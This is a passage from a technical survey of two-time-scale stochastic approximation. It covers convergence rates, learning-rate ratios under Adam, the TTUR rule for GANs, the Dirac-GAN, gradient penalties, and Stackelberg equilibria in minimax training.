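The rates so far describe what happens as n goes to infinity. A finite-time bound holds at every n, so it applies to a fixed budget, but its constants can make it uninformative.

*Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri, 2024) gives a bound for linear updates with α = 1. The bound's main term matches the exact limiting error, and its remainder shrinks faster than the main term. The remainder shrinks fastest at β = 3/4. Even then, in the simplest form of the bound, it shrinks relative to the main term only as n^(−1/8), and its constant may grow with the cube of the number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, such a bound gives almost no information about the error after 10,000 updates.

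Theorists have disagreed about whether decoupling still holds for nonlinear updates. Haque and colleagues list a 2021 analysis by Doan with a squared error of order log(n)/n^(2/3). According to Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Chandak later proved a rate of n^(−β) for a learner with step size proportional to 1/n, and conjectured that no faster rate was possible in general. Han, Li and Zhang recovered the decoupled 1/n rate by assuming that the updates are close to linear near the equilibrium, and their experiments suggested that some such assumption might be necessary.

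Sarkar and Aggarwal show that the answer depends on how smooth the updates are. Let e = w − λ(θ) be the evaluator's lag. Near the equilibrium, they write the lag's effect on the learner's direction as He + R(e), where H is a fixed matrix and the remainder satisfies

‖R(e)‖ ≤ L‖e‖^(1+ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1

A kink such as |e| has ρ = 0, while a smooth term such as e² has ρ = 1. If a(n) is proportional to 1/n and b(n) to n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, then for some constant C

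E‖θₙ − θ*‖² ≤ C · [n^(−1) + n^(−β(1+ρ))]

The bound therefore guarantees the 1/n rate exactly when β(1+ρ) ≥ 1. The lag is typically about √b(n) in size, and its sign keeps changing, so the linear term He averages out. But a term like |e|^(1+ρ) is never negative, so it pushes the learner in one direction by about n^(−β(1+ρ)/2), and squaring this gives the second term of the bound. Sarkar and Aggarwal construct a one-dimensional example with Gaussian noise where the error is this large, so a better proof could not remove the term.

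For β = 0.6, the threshold is ρ = 2/3. A smooth remainder gives the 1/n rate, but a kink gives only n^(−0.6). Ignoring constants, the typical error after a million updates is 0.001 with a smooth remainder and 0.016 with a kink. A larger β would narrow this gap, but it would also bring the two speeds closer together.

This sharp threshold comes with several conditions:

- With θ held fixed, the lag follows a linear equation that pulls it back to zero.
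- The learner's equation also pulls its error back to zero, and a₀ times the strength of that pull exceeds 1/2.
- The noise averages zero given the past, with bounded fourth moments for the evaluator and bounded variance for the learner.
- For general nonlinear schemes, the parameters stay near the equilibrium, and a separate argument bounds the size of the lag.

The threshold is also a worst case, since some remainders cancel by symmetry. Sarkar and Aggarwal propose a correction that restores the 1/n rate for every ρ by subtracting a running average of R(e). However, computing R(e) requires knowing the evaluator's distance from its best response, which is usually unknown in real training.

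All these bounds assume that the learner is drawn to a single equilibrium. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *A Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Optimization Framework with Applications in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, relax this for the learner, although they still require the evaluator to have one best response with a strong pull towards it. They tuned the exponents separately for four kinds of learner loss:

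| Learner's loss, given a settled evaluator | α | β | What shrinks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1 | 2/3 | squared distance from θ* | n^(−2/3) |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | 1 | 2/3 | gap to the lowest loss | n^(−2/3) |
| Convex | 3/4 | 1/2 | gap to the lowest loss, for averaged parameters | n^(−1/4) |
| Non-convex | 3/5 | 2/5 | smallest expected squared gradient so far | n^(−2/5) |

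Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. Neural networks generally belong in the last row, which has the weakest guarantee. This guarantee is that the expected squared gradient was small at some point in the run, but it may not be small at the final parameters. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many updates.

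In the last two rows β is at most 1/2, so these schedules violate A2. The two results are compatible because Zeng and colleagues bound an average over runs after finitely many updates, while Borkar's theorem concerns what almost every run does in the limit. But a developer who picks the exponents with the best finite-time bound for a non-convex loss can't rely on Borkar's guarantee.

### Equal and constant step sizes

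Heusel and colleagues write that with equal timescales, one can only prove that the updates return infinitely often to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that this neighbourhood can be very large. The updates may leave it after each visit, and the result does not limit how long they stay away.

Their appendix draws on two earlier results. Zhang and co-authors studied updates with biased gradient estimates and found that the size of the neighbourhood depends on the bias. In a network-flow problem, the parameters oscillated and kept returning to the neighbourhood when the errors were small, but typically diverged when the errors were large. DiCastro and Meir analysed an actor and a critic whose step sizes shrink at the same rate. Some terms in their bound on the neighbourhood shrink when a constant multiplier speeds up the critic. Another term reflects how badly the critic's features fit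 the true values, and no learning rate can remove it.

Heusel and colleagues' summary is too pessimistic, though, as a general statement about equal timescales. They note themselves that Zhang proved full convergence when the estimates are unbiased and the problem has a convex–concave structure. The worked example also converges at equal speeds. Ordinary single-timescale theory applies if the coupled equation for both sides is stable at a given step-size ratio.

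Constant step sizes cause a different problem, because the noise never dies away. Suppose the worked example uses step sizes a = 0.001 for the learner and b = 0.01 for the evaluator, with noise of standard deviation 1 in both. If both start at zero, the learner's distance from its target falls to about 0.03 after roughly 3,000 updates. By then the distance is no larger than the permanent scatter of θ around the target, so further training at the same rates barely helps. Halving both step sizes would reduce the scatter by a factor of √2 but double the time needed to reach that level.

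Haque and colleagues mention a 2024 analysis of linear updates with constant step sizes, in which progress is geometrically fast but a bias and a variance remain. Averaging the parameters over the end of a run can reduce the variance but not the bias.

### Schedules in real training

Training runs for large networks rarely use power schedules. A common choice is warm-up followed by cosine decay. The learning rate rises from near zero over the first few per cent of updates, then falls along half a cosine wave to zero or a small floor at a preset final update. If the learner and the evaluator both use this schedule with different peaks, their learning rates always change by the same factor, so the nominal ratio τ stays constant throughout the run.

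Using different schedules for the learner and the evaluator can change the ratio of their step sizes in unintended ways. If the evaluator warms up more slowly, it may be the slower of the two early on, when the learner's outputs are changing fast. If the evaluator's rate decays to zero while the learner's stops at a floor of 10% of its peak, the evaluator barely changes at the end of the run.

A fixed budget also violates the requirement that the step sizes add up to infinity. In the worked example, suppose both learning rates follow a cosine decay to zero over 2,000 updates, from peaks of 0.001 for the learner and 0.01 for the evaluator. The learner's step sizes then add up to only about 1. Without noise, θ starts at zero and stops at about 0.67, two-thirds of the way to the equilibrium. A longer run with the same peaks would go further.

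The optimiser complicates the ratio further. Most large networks train with Adam, which keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of its square. Each parameter moves by roughly

learning rate × m / √v

Dividing by √v means that the size of the loss hardly matters. Multiplying the evaluator's loss by 100 makes plain gradient steps 100 times larger but leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. The step size in the theorem's sense, the number that multiplies the gradient, is therefore the learning rate divided by √v, and the effective ratio is

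τ_eff ≈ τ · √(v_learner / v_evaluator)

Suppose the evaluator's learning rate is 10⁻⁴ and the learner's is 10⁻⁵, so the nominal ratio is 10. If typical gradients are 0.1 for the evaluator and 0.01 for the learner, both effective step sizes are 0.001 and the effective ratio is 1. In a real network, v differs between parameters, so there is no single effective ratio. The ratio can also drift during training, even with fixed learning rates. For example, if the evaluator's gradients shrink as its fit improves, Adam raises the evaluator's effective step size.

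Heusel and colleagues prove that Adam converges, but under conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The average squared gradients must be stationary, meaning their typical size does not change over time, but in co-training each side keeps changing the other's gradients. Adam's two averaging factors must also approach 1 as the step size shrinks, but developers usually keep them fixed, often at 0.9 and 0.999.

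Even the effective ratio does not measure how much one model disturbs the other, because a small parameter change in one network may alter its outputs more than a large change in another. When training on one set of face images, Heusel and colleagues gave the generator a learning rate 50 times the discriminator's. They argued that this was still compatible with the theory because learning rates do not translate directly into disturbances. If they are right, we cannot tell from the nominal ratio alone whether the evaluator is fast enough.

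A fixed ratio therefore usually describes practice better than a vanishing one, though under Adam the ratio is only approximately fixed. Fixing the ratio need not reduce accuracy much. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that for linear updates the learner's limiting error changes smoothly as the ratio of its step size to the evaluator's goes to zero. In the worked example with small constant steps and the same noise, the variance of θ is about a + a²/(2b), so an evaluator ten times as fast as the learner gives a variance only 5% above that of an infinitely fast one. A more serious risk is that the evaluator may be too slow relative to the learner for the equilibrium to be stable, in which case a longer run at the same ratio will not help.

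## The two time-scale update rule for generative adversarial networks

The best-known attempt to apply Borkar's theorem to deep networks is the two time-scale update rule (TTUR), which Heusel and colleagues proposed for GANs in 2017. The rule gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. Heusel and colleagues offered a proof that GANs trained this way converge, and in their experiments these GANs also produced better images. Most image generators now use other methods, but TTUR is still instructive because we can compare the theorem's requirements with the settings that worked.

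### Fitting a GAN to the theorem

The discriminator's parameters w are the fast variable and the generator's parameters θ are the slow one. The two losses don't have to sum to zero, so the result is meant to cover general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones. The noise assumption (A3) is the easiest to meet because each step draws a fresh random batch.

The Lipschitz assumption (A1) restricts the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Heusel and colleagues therefore exclude ReLU networks and suggest smooth alternatives such as ELU, which replaces the flat half with the curve eˣ − 1. A1 also requires the weights to stay bounded, because the gradient of a multi-layer network contains products of weights from different layers and so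 changes faster as the weights grow. The paper relies on the loss itself or on weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to keep them bounded (A6). The proof does not cover the DCGAN networks in the experiments, because they use ReLU and a leaky variant of it.

The proof also uses weight decay to add curvature to the discriminator's loss. If the generator is perfect, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. If the generator has collapsed onto a few kinds of image, the best discriminator outputs 0 where only generated images occur and 1 where only real ones do. In both cases its output is constant within each region, so the generator gets no gradient and the losses have no curvature. The pair is at an equilibrium but would not return to it after a small perturbation. Adding (μ/2)‖w‖² to the discriminator's loss adds μ to the curvature in every direction, which turns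 a flat minimum into a strict one. It also moves the minimum, so the guarantee applies to the penalised game.

Since a discriminator may have many minima, the paper relies on Karmakar and Bhatnagar's local version of the theorem. But its main text states Borkar's original conclusion, that the pair converges to (θ*, λ(θ*)), and gives the local version's extra condition on w and weaker conclusion only in an appendix. The paper also describes the limit as a local Nash equilibrium, but stability does not imply this, and the landscape −2θ² + 4θw − w² is a counterexample.

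### Adam as a heavy ball

The networks in the experiments train with Adam, which Heusel and colleagues compare to a heavy ball rolling with friction over the surface of a loss f:

d²θ/dt² + a(t) · dθ/dt + ∇f(θ) = 0

Adam's running average of gradients acts as the ball's velocity and a(t) as the friction. The ball's total energy, ½‖dθ/dt‖² + f(θ), falls at the rate a(t)‖dθ/dt‖² while the ball moves. This energy serves as a Lyapunov function, so the proof can reuse the window-by-window argument from 1997. The researchers also hoped that a heavy ball would roll through the small dips in the loss that correspond to a collapsed generator. They report that Adam considerably reduced such collapses on images of handwritten digits.

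Adam divides by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. The proof splits v into a long-run mean and a fluctuation around it. If the gradient's second moments are stationary, the mean is constant, and dividing by its square root only rescales the parameters. The fluctuation averages zero, so the proof can treat it as more noise. Both steps fail if the typical size of the gradients drifts, as it tends to in co-training.

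The energy argument also needs a fixed function f, which the discriminator has when the generator is frozen. The generator's slow equation, dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ)), descends a fixed function when the game is zero-sum, but in a general-sum game it may not follow the gradient of any function. The Adam result therefore covers fewer games than the result for plain gradient steps.

### The experiments

The paper scores images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which it introduced and which became a standard measure. One passes real and generated images through a trained image classifier, fits a Gaussian to each set of internal features, and computes the squared distance between the two Gaussians:

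FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C·C_r)^(1/2))

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for generated images, and m_r and C_r are those for real ones. A lower FID is better. In tests on face images, FID rose steadily with the amount of blur, noise or other damage.

They trained two kinds of GAN, DCGAN and WGAN-GP. DCGAN is a standard convolutional design. The discriminator in WGAN-GP outputs an unbounded score, and a penalty keeps the slope of that score close to 1. The baseline used one learning rate for both networks. For each method, they ran every image setting eight times and the text setting ten times. They tuned the learning rates to the largest values that kept training stable, and stopped when the best models no longer improved.

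| Model and data | TTUR rates (discriminator, generator) | Baseline rate | TTUR score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 1×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 photos | 1×10⁻⁴, 5×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 1×10⁻⁵, 1×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 1×10⁻⁵, 1×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 photos | 3×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 24.8 | 29.3 |
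| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 3×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| WGAN-GP, text, 4-grams | 3×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| WGAN-GP, text, 6-grams | 3×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The text rows come from the One Billion Word benchmark. Their scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how much the frequencies of short sequences in generated text differ from those in real text. The SVHN row has the same two scores as the CelebA row, which may be a copying error, so not counting it as separate evidence is safer.

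TTUR scored better in every row, much better in some image settings and slightly better on text. It was also more stable. The DCGAN baseline improved faster at first, but every baseline run on CelebA and LSUN later diverged. The baseline's scores on those two datasets come from 70,000 updates, compared with 225,000 and 340,000 for TTUR. Some of TTUR's advantage may come from tuning, since searching over two learning rates gives more chances to find a good setting than searching over one.

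TTUR made no visible difference to BEGAN, another GAN design, over eight runs on faces or on bedrooms. BEGAN holds the generator's loss at a fixed multiple of the discriminator's loss on real images. Heusel and colleagues explain that this also ties the two gradients together, so changing the learning rates alone does not separate the speeds.

### Which network was faster?

The theorem requires a fast discriminator and a slow generator, but in all four DCGAN settings the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. On CelebA, the only change from the baseline was to cut the discriminator's learning rate to one-fiftieth of its original value.

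In the WGAN-GP runs, TTUR set the discriminator's learning rate at three times the generator's, which looks closer to the theory, but updated the discriminator only once per generator update. The baseline updated it five times per generator update on images and ten times on text. Because Adam's learning rate roughly sets how far each update moves the parameters, the discriminator could move five or ten times as far as the generator in the baseline, and only three times as far under TTUR. By this rough count, every gain in the table came with a discriminator that was slower relative to the generator than in the baseline. The paper compared the WGAN-GP runs by elapsed time, so TTUR may have gained partly by fitting in more generator updates per minute.

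The paper responds that what matters is how much the generator disturbs the discriminator, which depends on the losses, the architectures, the optimiser and the strength of the signal reaching the generator as well as the learning rates. It shows a DCGAN run with the same learning rate for both networks in which the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose, as evidence that equal rates do not mean equal progress. It recommends choosing the two rates independently.

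The paper's toy problem supports this point, though it weakens the case for separate timescales. One player changes x to lower (1 + x²)(100 − y²), and the other changes y to raise it. With equal learning rates of 0.01 the players diverged, and with equal rates of 0.001 they converged slowly. They converged fastest with 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. Near the saddle point at the origin, the function curves 100 times as sharply in x as in y, so each step removes a fraction 200 × (learning rate) of x but only 2 × (learning rate) of y. At a rate of 0.01, x jumps to the other side of the origin without getting any closer. Lowering the rate for x to 0.0001 while keeping 0.01 for y makes both shrink by 2% per step, so the unequal learning rates worked by making the two players converge at the same speed.

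The reply is consistent with the theorem, which allows any initial ratio of learning rates as long as a(n)/b(n) tends to zero. In the experiments, however, the rates were constant, so the ratio never changed. The paper also does not measure the disturbance. It could have compared, for example, how much a generator step raises the discriminator's loss with how much the next discriminator step lowers it. Without such a measurement, any pair of rates that trains well can be said afterward to satisfy the condition, and the theorem cannot help to choose the rates beforehand. Tuning each network's rate separately is sensible advice, but it does not depend on Borkar's theorem.

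### A GAN that circles at every ratio

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) study a GAN with two parameters, θ and w. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score wx. The discriminator is trained to raise f(wθ) and the generator is trained to lower it, where f is an increasing function such as −log(1 + e^(−t)), the choice in the original GAN. They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Its only equilibrium is θ = w = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the score 0.

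When θ is positive, w grows and pushes θ down towards the data. But w keeps growing until θ reaches zero, so the push is strongest just as the generator arrives, and θ overshoots. The same then happens on the other side. With a timescale ratio τ, the limiting ODE is

dθ/dt = −f′(wθ) · w

dw/dt = τ · f′(wθ) · θ

Along any solution, τθ² + w² stays constant, so θ and w follow a closed loop forever. A larger τ makes them move around the loop faster. If w starts at zero, the generator overshoots the data by the same distance at every finite ratio. Mescheder and colleagues also tried two-timescale training on this example and saw no sign of convergence.

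In the landscape −2θ² + 4θw − w², the term −w² pulls the evaluator back towards its best response, and τ multiplies that pull. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has no such pull near the equilibrium for τ to multiply. Away from θ = 0, it also has no best response, because a steeper slope always scores better. The example therefore violates A4 and does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that a faster evaluator cannot make up for missing curvature.

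Real GANs can have the same problem. Images occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and a discriminator's score can slope in directions that lead out of that region without changing on any real image. Once the generator matches the data distribution, nothing flattens those slopes. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved local convergence, under further conditions, for data distributions that have a density. Even in the Dirac-GAN, replacing the score wx with w·eˣ gives the discriminator's loss some curvature, and the pair converges.

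Convergence also depends on the loss. Many GANs use a "non-saturating" generator loss, which gives the generator a stronger signal when the discriminator easily rejects its outputs. Mescheder and colleagues show that with this loss and equal speeds, the continuous Dirac-GAN spirals in to equilibrium, but extremely slowly. For the usual f, the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as √(8/t), so it takes about 80,000 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.01.

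Endless circling can also look like convergence under a weaker definition. Sato and Iiduka (2022), in *Existence and Estimation of Critical Batch Size for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse TTUR with constant learning rates, since those are what worked in practice. For any comparison point θ, they bound the average of (θₙ − θ) · ∇L_G(θₙ, wₙ) over N steps, where L_G is the generator's loss, by

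A/N + B/(batch size) + C

and they give a matching bound for the discriminator. Longer runs shrink the A term and larger batches shrink the B term. C remains, and the part of it that comes from Adam's momentum does not shrink with the learning rate either. The analysis assumes that gradients and parameters stay bounded. Over each full lap of the Dirac-GAN's loop, the averages on the left are exactly zero for both networks. A small value is therefore compatible with a pair that never settles.

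### Gradient penalties

Mescheder and colleagues supply the missing pull by penalising the slope of the discriminator's score D on real data, adding (γ/2) · E‖∇ₓD(x)‖² to its loss. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is w, so the penalty is (γ/2)w² and the discriminator's equation becomes

dw/dt = τ · [f′(wθ) · θ − γw]

The discriminator now has a best response for every θ, and the generator and discriminator converge from nearby starting points for every positive τ and γ. Here w is both the discriminator's slope and its only weight, so the weight decay that Heusel and colleagues recommend would have the same effect.

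Once the pull exists, the ratio affects how quickly the pair converges. With the original GAN's f, convergence near the equilibrium is fastest at τ = 1/γ², which means equal speeds for γ = 1 and a discriminator 100 times as fast for γ = 0.1. In the second case, the distance shrinks at rate 5, measured in the generator's time, compared with 0.05 at equal speeds. An infinitely fast discriminator would give a rate of only 2.5, so too large a ratio also slows convergence. Fiez and Ratliff found a similar trade-off between the penalty and the ratio when they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

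The penalty has to pull the discriminator's slope towards zero, but WGAN-GP's pulls the slope's size towards a positive value, usually 1. If the generator in the Dirac-GAN matches the data exactly, a settled WGAN-GP discriminator has slope 1 or −1 and pushes the generator away. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN-GP does not converge in this example with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. They suggest that two-timescale training might help, but here even an infinitely fast discriminator would keep pushing. Yet WGAN-GP produced the best LSUN score in the TTUR experiments. One explanation Mescheder and colleagues offer is that WGAN-GP circles so close to the equilibrium that the images are still good. If so, a low FID is not evidence that the parameters have converged.

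For larger GANs, they prove that the zero-centred penalty gives local convergence with small enough learning rates, even when the data occupy only a thin region. The proof doesn't require separate timescales, but it assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from the data, and that training uses exact gradients. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training was stable with the penalty, but without one the generator quickly collapsed to producing a few kinds of image.

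## Which equilibrium is reached, and how fast the evaluator must be

Although the title of the 2017 TTUR paper ends with "Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium", later work showed that a fast evaluator leads to local Stackelberg equilibria, some of which are not Nash equilibria. It also showed how fast the evaluator must be for a given equilibrium to attract nearby parameters. But no ratio of learning rates guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium from an arbitrary starting point. Nearly all of these results concern zero-sum games, in which the learner changes θ to lower a function f(θ, w) and the evaluator changes w to raise it.

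### Conditions on the derivatives

In a smooth game, both gradients are zero at either kind of equilibrium. A point with this property is a critical point, and its second derivatives help to show whether it is an equilibrium. Write f_θθ for the curvature of f in the learner's parameters and f_ww for its curvature in the evaluator's. The mixed derivative f_θw measures how much a change in w alters the learner's gradient. With many parameters these are matrices, and "positive" means that f curves upwards in every direction. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give these conditions for a critical point:

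- It is a strict local Nash equilibrium if f_θθ is positive and f_ww is negative.
- It is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, with the learner leading, if f_ww is negative and f_θθ − f_θw · f_ww⁻¹ · f_wθ is positive.

The long expression is a Schur complement. Its first term is the learner's curvature with the evaluator held fixed, and the rest is the curvature added by the evaluator's response. When θ changes slightly, the best response changes by −f_ww⁻¹ · f_wθ times as much, and this response can only raise f. It can therefore turn a direction in which f would decrease into one in which f increases, but never the reverse. So every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, but the converse is false.

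Some games have no local Nash equilibrium. In Jin and colleagues' example, f = sin(θ + w), the learner minimizes f and the evaluator maximizes it. At every point, at least one of them can do better by moving alone. But if the evaluator always moves second, it can return f to its maximum after any move by the learner. Every maximum of f is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium, though not a strict one, because f has the same value at all of them.

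The word "strict" matters for GANs. In the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, the origin is a local Nash equilibrium, but f_θθ and f_ww are both zero there, so the origin meets neither condition. The learner and evaluator circle it at every ratio of their speeds.

### Why a fast evaluator leads to Stackelberg points

The learner's gradient is taken with w held fixed, so it ignores the evaluator's reply. One might therefore expect training to miss the Stackelberg equilibria, which are defined by that reply. In a zero-sum game it does not. Let Φ(θ) = f(θ, λ(θ)) be the learner's loss after the evaluator has replied. By the chain rule,

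dΦ/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + ∂f/∂w · dλ/dθ

At the best response ∂f/∂w is zero, so the last term vanishes. A learner that follows its ordinary gradient against an evaluator at its best response therefore descends Φ, and the strict minima of Φ are the Stackelberg points. The last term generally does not vanish when the evaluator has its own loss.

Fiez and Ratliff observe that Heusel and colleagues' 2017 conclusion holds only if training starts close to a local Nash equilibrium. They also show that such an equilibrium is rarely strict in the case that matters most, where the generator matches the data exactly. If the discriminator also gives a score of zero everywhere near the data, then f_θθ is zero, so the point is never a strict local Nash equilibrium. With a gradient penalty, and under the assumptions of Mescheder and colleagues, the same point is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium.

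At a Stackelberg point that is not a Nash equilibrium, the learner stays put only because the evaluator adapts quickly to its changes. If developers freeze the evaluator there, the learner will move away from the point, as it does on the earlier landscape when w is frozen.

### Two quadratic games

Halving the landscape from the earlier sections gives f = −θ² + 2θw − ½w² = θ² − ½(w − 2θ)². We call this the ridge game because the evaluator's best responses form a ridge, w = 2θ, along which f equals θ². The second derivatives are f_θθ = −2, f_θw = 2 and f_ww = −1. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because f_θθ is negative. But the Schur complement is −2 − 2 · (−1) · 2 = 2, which is the curvature of θ², so the origin is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium.

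The training equations are

dθ/dt = 2θ − 2w

dw/dt = τ(2θ − w)

Their coefficients form a matrix with rows (2, −2) and (2τ, −τ). A linear system in two variables returns to the origin from every start exactly when the trace of its matrix is negative and the determinant is positive. Here

trace = 2 − τ

determinant = 2 · (−τ) − (−2) · 2τ = 2τ

The determinant is positive at every ratio τ, so the equilibrium is stable when the trace is negative. This happens only when τ is above 2, the threshold given earlier. When τ is exactly 2, the learner and evaluator circle the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

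Now take f = θ² + 2θw + ½w², which equals ½(w + 2θ)² − θ². For a fixed θ, the point w = −2θ is the bottom of a valley, where the evaluator's score is as low as it can be. In this valley game the evaluator has no best response, since moving further away always scores better. At the origin f_ww is 1, so the evaluator gains by moving in either direction, and the origin is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium. The training equations are

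dθ/dt = −2θ − 2w

dw/dt = τ(2θ + w)

with trace = τ − 2 and determinant = (−2) · τ − (−2) · 2τ = 2τ. The origin therefore attracts the pair when τ is below 2 and repels it when τ is above 2. This mirrors the ridge game because the valley game is the ridge game turned upside down, with the sign of w reversed. Its training paths are those of the ridge game run backwards.

So at equal learning rates, training leaves the equilibrium of the ridge game and settles at the non-equilibrium point of the valley game. In the valley game, both loss curves would go flat while the evaluator was at its worst possible score for the current learner. A slow evaluator favours the opposite order of play, in which the evaluator commits first. The learner would then reply with θ = −w, leaving the evaluator with a score of −½w², which is highest at w = 0. The origin is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium of the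 reversed game.

Some stable points are not equilibria, whichever side leads. Fiez and Ratliff built an example by combining a valley game with a ridge game that has weaker curvature for the learner, so that each side controls one parameter in each game. The critical point of the combined game is stable at equal learning rates. (The paper gives the stable range as τ between 0 and 2, but its eigenvalue formula gives ½ to 2.) They then built a more complicated game with the same behaviour near that point and two strict local Nash equilibria elsewhere. From a single starting point, training converged to the non-equilibrium at τ = 0.75, ended up circling it at τ = 2, and reached a Nash equilibrium at τ = 5 and τ = 12.

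### From an infinite ratio to a finite one

Jin and colleagues proved that, for games in general, the stable points of training as the ratio τ tends to infinity are exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria, with the possible exception of critical points where f_ww is singular, meaning that the evaluator's score has no curvature in some direction. They also proved that no fixed ratio is enough for every game. For any fixed τ, some game has a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium that is unstable, and some game has a stable point that is not an equilibrium, whichever player moves first.

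Real training always has a finite ratio, and that result leaves open whether each game has a finite ratio of its own that works. Fiez and Ratliff proved that it does. If neither f_ww nor the Schur complement is singular at a critical point, then the point is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if there is a finite τ* such that the point is stable for every τ above τ*. They also proved that if a point is stable at equal learning rates but is not a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, there is a finite τ₀ such that the point is unstable for every τ above τ₀.

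The proof tracks how the eigenvalues of the matrix of training coefficients change as τ grows. The point is stable when all of them have negative real parts. For large τ they split into two groups. One group, with one eigenvalue per learner parameter, approaches the eigenvalues of minus the Schur complement. The others are roughly τ times the eigenvalues of f_ww. In the ridge game at τ = 100, the eigenvalues are about −2.1 and −95.9, close to the predicted −2 and −100. So when τ is large enough, the point is stable exactly when the Schur complement is positive and f_ww is negative, which is the definition of a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium.

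Lowering the ratio until stability fails gives τ*. Eigenvalues move continuously with τ, so stability can change only when some of them reach the imaginary axis. The determinant is never zero here, so no eigenvalue can pass through zero, and they must cross as a pair, iω and −iω, whose sum is zero. Fiez and Ratliff construct a polynomial in τ that is zero whenever two eigenvalues sum to zero. Its largest positive root is τ*, and if it has no positive root, τ* is zero. With one parameter on each side, the sum of the two eigenvalues is the trace, so in the ridge game the condition reduces to 2 − τ = 0. The construction gave the exact threshold in their numerical examples. The corresponding construction for τ₀ gives a ratio that is large enough but may be larger than necessary.

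A strict local Nash equilibrium has τ* = 0. Near such a point, the learner's and evaluator's curvatures both damp the motion, while the interaction between them only rotates it. With θ and w measured from the equilibrium, ‖θ‖² + ‖w‖²/τ decreases for every τ > 0 because the two interaction terms cancel. Raising τ keeps the Nash points stable, stabilises the remaining strict Stackelberg points, and destabilises the points that are neither.

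The result extends to noisy gradients. Suppose the noise satisfies A3, the learner and evaluator share a step-size schedule that meets A2's conditions on the sums, and the evaluator's gradient is multiplied by a constant τ. If τ > τ*, training that stays near the equilibrium converges to it with probability 1. The theorem as printed allows every positive τ, but its proof needs τ > τ*, and the ridge game at τ = 1 shows why. Unlike Borkar's theorem, this one does not require the ratio to grow without limit.

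Noise might still carry the pair out of the neighbourhood where the theorem applies. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that when training starts close enough to a stable point, small enough steps make the probability of converging to it arbitrarily close to 1. The result assumes equal learning rates, but measuring the evaluator's parameters in different units converts any fixed ratio into equal rates. Training θ and w at ratio τ is the same as training θ and u = w/√τ at equal rates on a rescaled version of the game.

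### How large the ratio has to be

Knowing that a finite τ* exists does not say whether it is 2 or 2 million. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, relate it to the evaluator's condition number κ = L/μ. Here L is a bound on the size of all the second derivatives near the equilibrium, and μ is the evaluator's smallest curvature. They show that a ratio above κ is always enough for local convergence, given small enough steps, and that for some games a ratio of κ or less is not. Their hard case is

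f = −(L/2)θ² + Lθw − (μ/2)w²

The training matrix for this family of games has trace L − τμ, which is negative only if τ > L/μ. The ridge game is the case L = 2 and μ = 1, so its threshold of 2 is the worst possible for its condition number. The family also illustrates Jin and colleagues' negative result, since for any fixed τ one can choose L/μ larger than τ.

Making the evaluator much faster than necessary can slow convergence. In the ridge game, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at rate 0.5 in the learner's time when τ = 3. The rate peaks at about 4.8 near τ = 11.7, then falls towards 2 as τ grows further. The peak is at the boundary between spiralling into the equilibrium and approaching it directly. Fiez and Ratliff observed in their simulations that some cycling speeds up convergence. The slowdown is greater if the evaluator's step size is already as large as stability allows, because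 the ratio can then rise only if the learner slows down. In that case, τ = 100 needs about 20 times as many updates as τ = 11.7. Li and colleagues' general bound on the number of updates also grows in proportion to the ratio once it is above 2κ.

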